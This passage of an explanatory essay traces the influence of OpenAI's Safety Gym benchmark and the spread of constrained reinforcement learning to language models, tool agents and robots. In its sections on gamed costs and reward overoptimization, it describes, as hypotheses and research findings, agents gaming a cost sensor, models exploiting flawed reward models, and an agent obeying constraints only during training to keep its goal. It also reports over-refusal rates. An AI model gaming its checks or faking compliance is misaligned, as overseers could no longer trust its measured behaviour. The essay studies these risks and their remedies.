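Here $S_{2021}$ is the number of safe RL papers in 2021, $R_{2021}$ is the number of all RL papers, and $\hat{s}$ is the share that safe RL would have had without Safety Gym. The first two are matters of counting. The third is a guess, and the answer depends mostly on it. The numbers in this example are invented:

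| Invented figures | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All RL papers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Safe RL papers | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| Share | 3% | 5% | 7.5% |

Safe RL tripled after 2019, from 100 papers a year to 300. Three reasonable guesses about $\hat{s}$ give three very different estimates of the benchmark's effect:

| Share without Safety Gym | Expected share in 2021 | Expected papers | Effect of Safety Gym |
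|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its 2019 level | 5% | 200 | +100 |
| Rises by another two percentage points | 7% | 280 | +20 |
| Grows by another two thirds | 8.3% | 333 | −33 |

If safe RL's share of papers would otherwise have stayed constant, the benchmark would account for half of the 200 additional papers. If the share was already rising by two points every two years, the benchmark would account for a tenth. If the share was growing proportionally, safe RL fell short of its earlier trend, and the estimate is negative. The constant share is the least plausible of these assumptions because there is evidence of growth before 2019, but any argument that simply compares the years before and after the release relies on it.

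A positive result would still not prove that Safety Gym brought in new researchers, because those already in the field may have written more papers when the benchmark saved them time. If the middle estimate is right and half of its 20 extra papers came from people new to safety, recruitment would explain 10 of the 200 additional papers, or 5%. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else specific to safe RL that happened around 2019, such as new interest from makers of self-driving cars.

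Author histories would help with both problems. A researcher could find the proportion of authors on Safety Gym papers who had never published on safety before, and compare it with the proportion for safe RL papers from the same years that used other tasks. A higher proportion in the Safety Gym group would be evidence that the benchmark brought in new researchers. The evidence would be stronger if those authors went on to publish more safety research, and stronger still if they said in a survey that they started because of the benchmark. Even then, a beginner might have chosen safe RL first and then picked Safety Gym as the easiest place to begin.

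### What researchers would have used instead

The existence of other test tasks also limits how much growth Safety Gym can have caused. Before 2019, researchers already had the Circle and Gather tasks, the DeepMind gridworlds, simulated robots with torque limits and many small problems of their own. Control engineers had pendulums and quadrotors. All of these groups were already publishing without a shared benchmark, although the lack of one made their results hard to compare.

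More suites appeared soon afterwards. Google researchers released RWRL, a set of tasks with optional safety constraints, in 2020. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* drew on environments from several earlier papers, and Toronto's safe-control-gym extended OpenAI's general toolkit and did not need Safety Gym's code. Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD were developed directly from Safety Gym, and CRAX took four of its eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Without Safety Gym, these three would have looked different or might not exist.

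Without Safety Gym, most researchers already in the field would probably have kept using their own tasks for another year or two and then adopted another benchmark. The largest loss would have been the 2019 comparison, which led Stooke and colleagues to improve the Lagrangian method within a year. Researchers working on separate tasks might have taken much longer to discover the weakness of Constrained Policy Optimization.

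## The dispute over whether constraints help with alignment

Even if Safety Gym brought in few new researchers, it could still matter for AI alignment in general. That depends on whether constraints help when people can't fully state what they want. Ray and colleagues raised the main objection in the benchmark paper, and much of their answer was conjecture. Later experiments support parts of that answer and count against others.

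### The specification objection

Constraints don't remove the specification problem, because someone still has to write the agent's reward and usually a cost function, and a mistake in either can make the agent unsafe. Critics could therefore say that constrained RL changes where the alignment problem arises but doesn't solve it.

In PointGoal1, the vase adds no cost, so a robot that knocks it over in every episode but never enters a hazard has a perfect cost of zero. Safety Gym's designers left the vase out of the cost on purpose, but a designer who forgot to include it would get the same result. A stricter limit or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the cost doesn't measure what happens to the vase.

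Ray and colleagues argued that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. That is probably true, but the objection is that a designer may not know which one to write. By 2019, many AI safety researchers were trying to avoid hand-written objectives for this reason. Some trained agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and others penalized side effects in general.

Ray and colleagues replied that constraints fit well with this work, because methods that learn a reward from human data can also learn a cost. They conjectured that an agent would learn safety requirements more easily if its designers kept "do"s and "don't"s apart, and that a learned prohibition would carry over to new tasks better than a learned reward. They tested none of this in their 2019 experiments, since all of Safety Gym's costs are hand-written.

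### Learning a cost from demonstrations

Researchers have since developed methods for inferring constraints from the behaviour of experts who follow them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) reviewed this work as a field of its own in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

The main difficulty is that a demonstration doesn't reveal why the expert avoided something. If a cook never enters the pantry while making toast, the pantry may be off limits, or the cook may have had no reason to go there. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, used the task's reward to tell these cases apart. If a route through the pantry would have been faster and the cook still went around, a prohibition is the likely explanation. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

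1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current guess at the constraint.
2. Compare its behaviour with the expert's, and choose a new constraint that penalizes the policy as much as possible relative to the expert.

The first step in Kim and colleagues' method for learning costs is ordinary constrained RL. For this step, they used the PID Lagrangian method, which Stooke and colleagues had developed on Safety Gym.

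In simple tests, a four-legged robot had to stay below a certain speed or on one side of a line. The algorithm recovered both limits, but it was limited to linear functions of the robot's speed or position. A harder test used a maze with permeable walls, where each step inside a wall had a cost of 1, and the algorithm had to infer the walls' locations from demonstrations. With demonstrations of a single task, it inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. When it learned from all ten together, it approximately recovered the real walls.

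The maze supports the first part of the 2019 reply, but it also shows how much information learning a prohibition can require. Kim and colleagues proved that an algorithm can identify a constraint exactly if it has as many suitably different expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. Even a small grid can have thousands of these combinations. They considered this requirement too demanding and proved a weaker guarantee for agents that have seen enough tasks, which covers average safety over new tasks of the same kind but not safety on each task.

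The method also assumes that the reward is correct. If the cook avoids the pantry because it is cold, and the reward doesn't account for comfort, the algorithm will treat the pantry as forbidden. Omissions in the reward thus cause errors in the cost function, which is close to what the critics had predicted.

Kim and colleagues generated all of these demonstrations with agents trained under the true constraint rather than collecting them from people, so the tests show that an algorithm can recover a rule that another program already follows. Safe RLHF is a more direct test of learning from people because it learns a cost from human judgements of a language model's answers.

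### Whether it helps to keep prohibitions separate

Ray and colleagues expected that separating "do"s from "don't"s would save data, because an algorithm that is given some of a problem's structure has fewer possibilities to search. The alternative is to add prohibitions to the reward as penalties. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed doing this with standard methods for inferring rewards, and its experiments showed no loss of performance.

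Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches mathematically. One method learned a separate cost. The other learned a correction, a number for each state and action that it added to the known reward. The bound on the number of samples was higher for the separate cost, by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

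where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 100. The extra samples go into estimating which actions would have earned more than the expert's, since those are the ones that must have been forbidden. In small gridworlds, the correction also converged faster in the environment where both methods learned.

This is evidence against the 2019 conjecture, at least for an agent that stays in one environment. The test is incomplete because both methods started with the correct task reward. Ray and colleagues were also considering agents that have to learn what to do and what to avoid from the same human data, and separating the two could be more useful there.

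### Whether a learned prohibition transfers

The transfer argument in the 2019 paper is about a robot on an assembly line. A reward learned for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads, but a cost for hitting a person is relevant whatever the robot builds.

Yue and colleagues give an example of how a penalty can fail where a prohibition still works. An agent can take an unsafe path worth 2 points or a safe path worth 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 on the unsafe path explains that choice. The agent then moves to an environment with slightly different rewards. (The table uses one possible value for the size of the change.)

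| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Path the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 1 | Unsafe |
| Original reward with correction | 0.5 | 1 | Safe |
| New reward | 2.5 | 0.5 | Unsafe |
| New reward with the old correction | 1 | 0.5 | Unsafe |

The correction was only just large enough to offset the old rewards, so it failed when the rewards changed, just as the collision penalty stopped working when the warehouse owner doubled the points per delivery. A rule that forbids the unsafe state outright still works, because no reward can outweigh it.

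The researchers then tested both methods in four gridworlds. The reward for reaching the target rose from 1 point during learning to 2, 7, 7 and 15 points in new versions of the gridworlds, where the agent's moves were also more often random. The learned corrections led to unsafe policies there, while the learned costs kept the agent safe and let it earn about as much as the expert. This result is the best support for the 2019 conjecture, although raising the reward as much as fifteenfold was bound to expose the weakness of a fixed penalty.

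The guarantee behind this result applies only to hard constraints, and only where the same actions are unsafe in both environments. With a limit on average cost, an agent can visit any state as long as it does so rarely enough, so the proof no longer rules out unsafe behaviour. Yue and colleagues argue that even then a separate cost is better than a correction, because changes in the reward don't affect the cost. Most Safety Gym experiments limited average cost to 25, so the strongest form of the transfer argument doesn't cover them.

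Another problem is that a constraint learned on one machine may not transfer to another. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that, under ideal conditions, an algorithm that observes someone driving through a forest without hitting a tree learns the set of states from which that driver could no longer avoid one. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube. It depends on the car's brakes and steering as well as on the trees.

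Suppose the car is heading straight for a tree at 10 metres per second and can't swerve. If its brakes take off 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids being any closer at that speed. A heavy truck that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres. If the truck is 15 metres away, the constraint still allows its position, although a crash is now certain. A safety filter that checked only the present state would therefore intervene too late to prevent the truck from crashing. A truck trained never to enter the forbidden states would learn to brake earlier and would be safe. For a sports car that can stop in 5 metres, the same constraint is safe but stricter than necessary.

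Overly strict constraints also appeared in experiments. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took constraints learned on a four-legged robot and applied them to a simpler robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs. The constraints from two comparison methods forbade too much, and the new robots earned less reward under them than an agent that simply maximized reward in an environment without the constraints.

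The rule "Do not strike a human" can be worded the same way for every task, but a robot needs it as a function of sensor readings and joint positions. That function depends on the robot and on how well it recognizes people. The evidence supports Ray and colleagues' claim that prohibitions transfer better than penalties when only the task changes, but it is weaker when the robot or its surroundings change as well.

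### Hubinger, Shah and Ray

Soon after the release, three alignment researchers discussed Safety Gym online. Evan Hubinger was interested in agents that learn their own goal during training, which may differ from the one their designers rewarded. He gave the example of an agent trained in small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then placed in a larger maze where the arrow and the exit are in different places. If the agent has learned to look for green arrows, it will explore the maze to find the arrow, but it has no reason to try both places to discover which one its designers meant.

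Good exploration makes an agent with the wrong goal more capable without correcting that goal. Hubinger thought this could be the worst combination, because the agent gets better at pursuing the wrong thing. He valued research like Safety Gym for keeping agents out of traps in their environment, but he saw correcting their goals as a separate and neglected problem.

Rohin Shah objected to using the name "safe exploration" for two problems he considered almost unrelated. In machine learning, the term usually means that the agent makes no harmful mistakes. Hubinger seemed to be asking whether an agent might deceive or hurt people through the way it explores. Shah read Safety Gym as making two proposals, both more modest. The first was that designers should specify objectives as a reward plus constraints, since the right penalty weight is hard to find. The second was that they should count constraint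 violations throughout training to measure regret, the harm done before the agent learns a good policy.

Hubinger replied that "accidental mistake" had no clear meaning. He said it could mean any failure the engineer did not intend, which covers most of AI safety, or an agent's failure to achieve its own goal, in which case preventing accidents only makes the agent more capable. He preferred to define the research by the kind of exploration it improves. An agent explores within an episode when it looks around for the exit. It explores across episodes when the training algorithm makes it try something unpromising to help it learn, which can do damage in the meantime. OpenAI's release post had given the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

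Shah answered that he had been describing how the field used the term, and that he did not think the definition suited very powerful systems either. He defended it for existing systems, arguing that engineers who want to train a self-driving car without a single collision can use their own knowledge to guide the training, so it doesn't matter what the car would count as an accident.

Hubinger also regarded constraints as part of the training objective in a slightly different form. On that view, constrained RL is mostly a way to specify what the designer wants, and only partly a method of safe exploration. The Lagrangian method largely supports this view, since it turns the constraint into a weighted term in the objective. Shah noted that the designer doesn't have to find the weight. Expressing the cost function as a constraint doesn't make it more likely to be correct.

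Alex Ray, first author of the Safety Gym paper, agreed with much of this but doubted that the distinctions would last. People learn without dividing their lives into episodes, and he expected AI systems to do the same eventually, which would merge the two kinds of exploration. He also expected a smooth range between wanted and unwanted behaviour instead of a sharp line around accidents. A robot arm, for example, should avoid both crashing into a table and making movements that wear out its joints. Ray repeated a joke that current methods learn not to hit a wall by hitting it millions of times, and he thought agents should learn such things from as little experience as possible.

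The joke fairly describes the 2019 tests, whose target allowed agents a huge number of unsafe steps. But Ray's smooth range doesn't fit the case for constraints very well. He and his co-authors had preferred a limit because safety requirements usually have a point beyond which lower cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. Wear on a joint has no obvious such point, so a small penalty may describe it better than a limit.

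Hubinger accepted that the line between episodes might blur, but said his concern would remain because an agent that learns continuously still explores in service of the goal it has. Ray's argument was about how efficiently an agent learns what its designers penalize, which doesn't guarantee that it ends up with the goal they intended. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space* later made a similar distinction between exploring what a model does and exploring why it does it. A reward reveals much less about why a model acts, because several motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour.

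### Unintended goals and gamed costs

A constraint can limit the damage from a wrong goal if its cost function includes that damage. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a point each time it scans a parcel at the loading dock, and it learns to scan the same parcel over and over. A limit of two collisions per shift still protects the people around it. But the limit doesn't get the parcels delivered, and a designer would have to think of repeated scanning before adding a constraint to forbid it.

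The protection also has to work outside the training environment. An agent that learned to look for green arrows instead of exits could mislearn a prohibition in the same way. If every hazard in training is blue, it may learn to avoid blue circles and then drive into a red one. Safety Gym's random layouts don't test for this, because hazards look the same in every layout. A filter outside the policy avoids this weakness because it blocks unsafe actions whatever the policy has learned, but it still needs a correct description of what is unsafe.

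The cost signal can be the weak point too. Suppose the robot detects collisions with a sensor on its front bumper, and the owner's limit of two applies to what the sensor records. These numbers are invented:

| Driving style | Deliveries per shift | Actual collisions | Recorded collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, forwards | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Fast, in reverse | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| Careful, forwards | 8 | 2 | 2 |

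The best policy that meets the limit is to drive fast in reverse. An algorithm that solves the constrained problem perfectly would choose this policy, and Safety Gym's ranking rule would put it first. A Lagrangian method could even push the robot towards it. The method increases the weight on recorded collisions while the robot drives fast and forwards, and reversing reduces the number recorded while losing far fewer deliveries than driving carefully would.

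A limit of zero would rule out reversing in this example, but would still allow a way of driving that the sensor misses entirely. The owner would have to compare the sensor's record with the actual damage, which no constrained algorithm does by itself. Learning the cost function from people has a similar weakness, because they can only object to harm they notice.

An agent that understood its own training would be harder still to correct. If it wanted to keep its goal, it could obey every constraint during training to avoid being changed, then stop obeying them afterwards. Its training cost would look the same as that of an agent that had learned the rule properly, so a low cost would be no evidence of its intentions. Constraints could still restrict such an agent if something outside it enforced them.

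### Where maps of AI safety place safe RL

Surveys of AI safety mostly treat safe RL separately from the study of goals. In the 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, unsafe exploration was the fifth most common of eight kinds of risk, ahead of adversarial attacks. They classified conflicts between an agent's goals and human preferences as a different risk, lack of control enforcement. The boundary isn't strict, since they also counted unintended behaviour from a wrongly specified reward as unsafe exploration. They noted that earlier work on training safer agents mainly addressed technical problems of RL, while recent studies more often try to align rewards with human goals.

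An informal 2025 taxonomy of technical AI safety lists safe RL and control under robustness and reliability, alongside handling unfamiliar conditions and measuring uncertainty. Its examples include constrained Markov decision processes and safe exploration. Learning human values, reward hacking and unintended goals appear elsewhere in the taxonomy. The DeepMind gridworlds paper made nearly the same distinction in 2017.

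Safe RL is much less visible in research from the leading AI companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into categories:

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (how models work internally) | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
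| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately built examples of misaligned models | 1 |
| Safety of several interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues' list has no category for safe RL, although one of its sources, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", covered safe exploration. The closest example in their discussion of the categories is a 2022 paper by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, listed under safety by design. They describe it as an attempt to build agents that respect specific constraints instead of pursuing a goal as efficiently as possible. That aim is similar to constrained RL's, but the paper doesn't use the standard method of setting a limit on a cost.

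This shows where the companies' published work was concentrated between January 2022 and July 2024, the period the search covered. Almost two fifths of the papers were about human feedback, which Ray and colleagues had hoped to combine with constraints. The companies may still have published work on constrained RL, because each paper was put only in the category that fitted it best, and a paper on constraints could be among those on human feedback or robustness. The search also left out earlier work, including Safety Gym and the 2020 paper on PID Lagrangian control.

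## Constraints in the training of language models and general agents

Ray and colleagues suggested in 2019 that methods for learning a reward from people could also learn a cost. In 2023, researchers at Peking University tried this with a language model. Others have since added constraints to the training of chatbots, agents that use software tools, and robots that follow written instructions. Most of this work uses the mathematics of constrained RL but not Safety Gym's tasks. Anthropic and Microsoft, which both described their safety training in 2026, rely mainly on other methods.

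### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats a language model as a policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. An RL algorithm then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

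A single comparison can mix two questions. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. A crowdworker who has to pick one must decide how much each quality counts. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore collected the two judgements separately:

1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
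2. They rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The researchers train a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.
4. An RL algorithm trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost within a limit.

The cost model estimates the probability that people will judge answer $y_1$ more harmful than answer $y_2$ as

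$$P(y_1 \text{ more harmful than } y_2) = \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Rankings alone can't determine the cost at which an answer becomes harmful, because adding 5 to every cost would leave the differences between them unchanged. The safety labels set this threshold at zero. Training treats $\sigma(C(y))$ as the probability that $y$ is harmful, so a cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of harm and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance.

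Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They considered this too difficult to guarantee with RL, so they limited the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y)\big] \le d.$$

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on cost during training, as it did for Safety Gym's robots. It has the same weakness, because the limit applies to the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −1, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

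### What the 2023 experiment found

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but readily gave harmful answers. Dai and colleagues trained it in three rounds, collecting new answers and judgements each time. From the second round on, researchers also looked for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added them to the training set.

The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also compared the final model's answers with Alpaca's. The final model's Elo rating, a score calculated from such comparisons, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the final model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

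The fall from 53% to 2% reflects more than the constraint, because the three rounds also added data and targeted the model's known weaknesses. A comparison of the adaptive weight on cost with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is more informative. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and those of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 came closer but still did worse than the adaptive weight when GPT-4 judged the responses. A weight between those tested might have done better, but finding it would have taken more training runs.

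Safe RLHF also tested the 2019 conjecture that safety requirements are easier to learn if designers keep them separate from the task. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF with those overall preferences made the model much more helpful but reduced harm far less than Safe RLHF did. These results support the conjecture, although Safe RLHF differed from ordinary RLHF in both its labels and its training method.

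The limit applies to the cost model's scores, but in the second and third rounds the model misjudged the safety of about 15% of test answers. The 2.45% figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from human judgments.

### Limits on the reward

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, so a language model can score higher by writing worse answers. It might, for example, become wordy or invent details to sound expert. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) used constraints to stop training from raising a score too far. Its first version was released in the same month as Safe RLHF.

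They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other text measures in place of human ratings. As training raised either reward, this average first rose and then fell. They called the reward value at which it began to fall the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the two proxy points found separately.

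Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring each reward to equal its value at the joint proxy point. Each reward had a Lagrange multiplier that could be positive or negative, so it could push the reward up or down. Over five runs, this method scored higher than PPO with fixed weights. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Adding constraints was not enough by itself, since another constrained method, which capped the rewards and the distance from GPT-2, did not do as well.

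Constraints can stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward, but this method needs some access to the true objective to find the proxy points, where the flaw begins. Here, an automatic calculation that took little compute provided that access, whereas a company would need new human ratings.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji and others, 2025) extended the Peking group's method to models that also take images as input, and reported improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. It kept the ratings for the two strictly separate. Raters scoring helpfulness had to ignore safety, so a plain refusal scored 0 out of 3 even if the request was dangerous.

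Many developers have since moved from PPO to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to one prompt and compares them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) showed that this division can make a safety constraint useless.

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being harmful and a reward of $1-p$. The Lagrangian method subtracts a further $\lambda p$, which leaves $1-(1+\lambda)p$. The table uses two answers with invented probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6.

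| Weight on cost, λ | Total rewards | Average and standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.2 | +1 and −1 |
| 4 | 0 and −2 | −1 and 1 | +1 and −1 |

Raising the weight on the cost spreads the combined rewards further apart, but standardization divides by that spread and cancels the effect. The weight can therefore keep rising without changing what the model learns. One remedy is to standardize reward and cost separately and then apply the weight.

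Han found another problem in the cost signal, which came from an existing language model that estimated whether an answer was harmful or a refusal. Training had two limits: at most 10% harmful answers to dangerous requests and at most 10% refusals of legitimate ones. The estimates ranked answers well, but the average refusal estimate was 16 percentage points too high. If $\varepsilon$ is the limit and $b$ the average error, the Lagrangian method aims for a true rate of

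$$\varepsilon - b = 0.10 - 0.16 = -0.06.$$

A refusal rate of −6% is impossible, so the weight on refusals kept rising and discouraged refusing in general. An independent judge found that the model wrongly refused only about 2% of legitimate requests. Han corrected the averages with about 200 labelled answers per question. The table gives the results on new prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Harmful answers to dangerous requests | Refusals of legitimate requests |
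|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Constrained GRPO, uncorrected estimates | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, corrected estimates | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The corrected method roughly halved the harm, but it increased wrong refusals on these 100 legitimate requests, which were chosen because they look risky. Harm rates on new prompts also did not match the limits. In another test, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% produced harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Stricter limits gave safer models, but the strictest model exceeded its limit.

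Other researchers have questioned the adaptive weight or used it differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaced it with a fixed penalty. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged. They calculated a weight from a small set of examples and used it to choose among the model's possible answers. Their theory covers the choice between complete answers, but the version that guides each token is a heuristic.

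Constraints in this literature don't always concern safety. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems and made correctness a constraint, so that the models could not gain reward by giving short but wrong answers. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, another way of combining several rewards. PPO-Lagrangian, one of the 2019 baseline algorithms, reached 89.1% but had to train an additional network.

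### Agents that use tools

When an agent browses the web or calls other programs, some of its costs are easy to count. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) combines limits on requests with costs for delays and failed actions. These signals come directly from the agent's activity, so no one has to judge whether a step was harmful. But they mostly measure expense and reliability, so an agent could satisfy all of these constraints and still delete the wrong file.

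*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) argues against limiting average cost, because the average can stay within the limit even when many requests go over budget. Its method therefore applies Lagrange multipliers to whether each request stays within budget.

Agents can also be trained for safety without explicit limits. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to use tools safely with a single reward that has several parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GRPO, with one reward for each complete attempt, is fast becoming the standard for training agents. A designer who combines safety and success in that reward has to decide how much weight to give each, which is the problem that constrained RL was supposed to remove.

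### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, also from the Peking group, trained such models with a cost limit. This work is closer to Safety Gym than work on chatbots is, because the agent again moves among objects it can damage.

The tasks take place in simulated homes drawn from 150,000 indoor scenes. The robot has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Hand-written rules add a cost of 1 for each unsafe event, such as getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that has left the camera's view, knocking over fragile items or touching a hot stove. The simulator records every collision and object position, so the program can check these rules exactly.

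The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same kind of model with RL for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that adds a fixed penalty for unsafe events. SPOC, the starting model, learned by imitation.

| Method | Find: success / cost | Pick up: success / cost | Find and pick up: success / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |
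| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SPOC | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |

SafeVLA's total cost across the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was higher in each task. Constrained agents in Safety Gym usually gave up much of their reward. SafeVLA probably avoided this because unsafe events in a home, such as repeated collisions, often get in the way of the task too. FLaRe's failed attempts did tend to have higher costs than its successful ones.

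Part of the improvement came from the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same algorithm in simplified single rooms without the deliberate hazards, the safety cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly higher than the fixed-penalty version's, and success fell to 64.5%.

The cost limit was also relative. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 unsafe events per attempt at finding an object. If FLaRe had incurred twice the cost, the limit would have been twice as high. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it doesn't establish how much damage would be acceptable in a home.

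Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, criticized SafeVLA for limiting only average cost and for penalizing risk even where the robot is in no danger. They had a vision-language model score camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and calibrated the scores with only one safe-or-unsafe label per episode. A second network then learned to predict the worst safety score the robot would get if it acted as safely as possible from then on. Where this network predicted that the robot could stay safe, they trained the robot only to do the task, and elsewhere only to get back to safety.

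Across five test environments, ShieldVLA's costs were on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. It still uses adaptive weights, which put more emphasis on safety when the average cost exceeds a budget. Its estimate of danger is learned, so a low measured cost doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay safe.

Researchers have also tried to get the cost signal from something other than a simulator, or to enforce constraints outside training. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot's policy inside a learned video model that predicts collision risk. *VLSA* (2025) argues that RL makes safety a soft goal, and adds a layer that enforces constraints while the robot is operating.

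### What these methods inherited from Safety Gym

Similar methods can reach a new field because the same people bring them, because researchers learn the same mathematics from an older source, or because researchers use the Safety Gym benchmark and its software. Only some of these links are evidence that Safety Gym influenced the later work.

| Work | Authors who worked on Safety Gym or its successors | Mathematics | Test tasks |
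|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Members of the Peking group | Lagrangian method | Written prompts |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | None | Lagrangian method with bounded weights | Everyday conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Members of the Peking group | Lagrangian method | Their own simulated homes |
| Tayal and Nambi | None | Reachability from control theory, with an adaptive weight | Navigation and robot arms |
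| Han | None | Lagrangian method | Requests with images |

The link through shared authors is strongest at Peking University. At least five of Safe RLHF's eight authors also wrote OmniSafe, the group's library of safe RL algorithms. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) lists OmniSafe's authors in its references.

Researchers who moved from constrained reinforcement learning to language models did not always bring its methods with them. Alex Ray, the first author of the Safety Gym paper, also co-authored OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which used a learned reward and no separate safety cost.

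Shared mathematics is weaker evidence of Safety Gym's influence. Dai and colleagues credit their constrained objective to a 2017 paper by Yinlam Chow and others, and the Lagrangian method to Dimitri Bertsekas's work on nonlinear programming, both of which predate Safety Gym. RLHF also often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, a similar mechanism that did not require Safety Gym. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the weight on this penalty acts like a Lagrange multiplier if it rises when the model is beyond a set distance and falls when the model is within it.

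Safety Gym had a small influence on the mathematics, through a practical adjustment rather than the main idea. Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multipliers between fixed bounds, following several earlier papers. One of these was the 2020 paper on PID Lagrangian control, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel wrote partly in response to the Safety Gym results.

None of the five works in the table used Safety Gym's tasks. Zhang and colleagues built new tasks because existing safe RL benchmarks had simplified physics or unrealistic images. The baseline algorithms and later software have spread further than the tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost from preferences, then trains its policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which it credits to Ray and colleagues. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) modifies OmniSafe's version of the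 same algorithm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method on language models using the Peking group's published data and reward model.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) discusses Safety Gym and SafeVLA together as examples of constrained learning. They share that framework, but this doesn't show that one led to the other.

### Whether training moved into the real world

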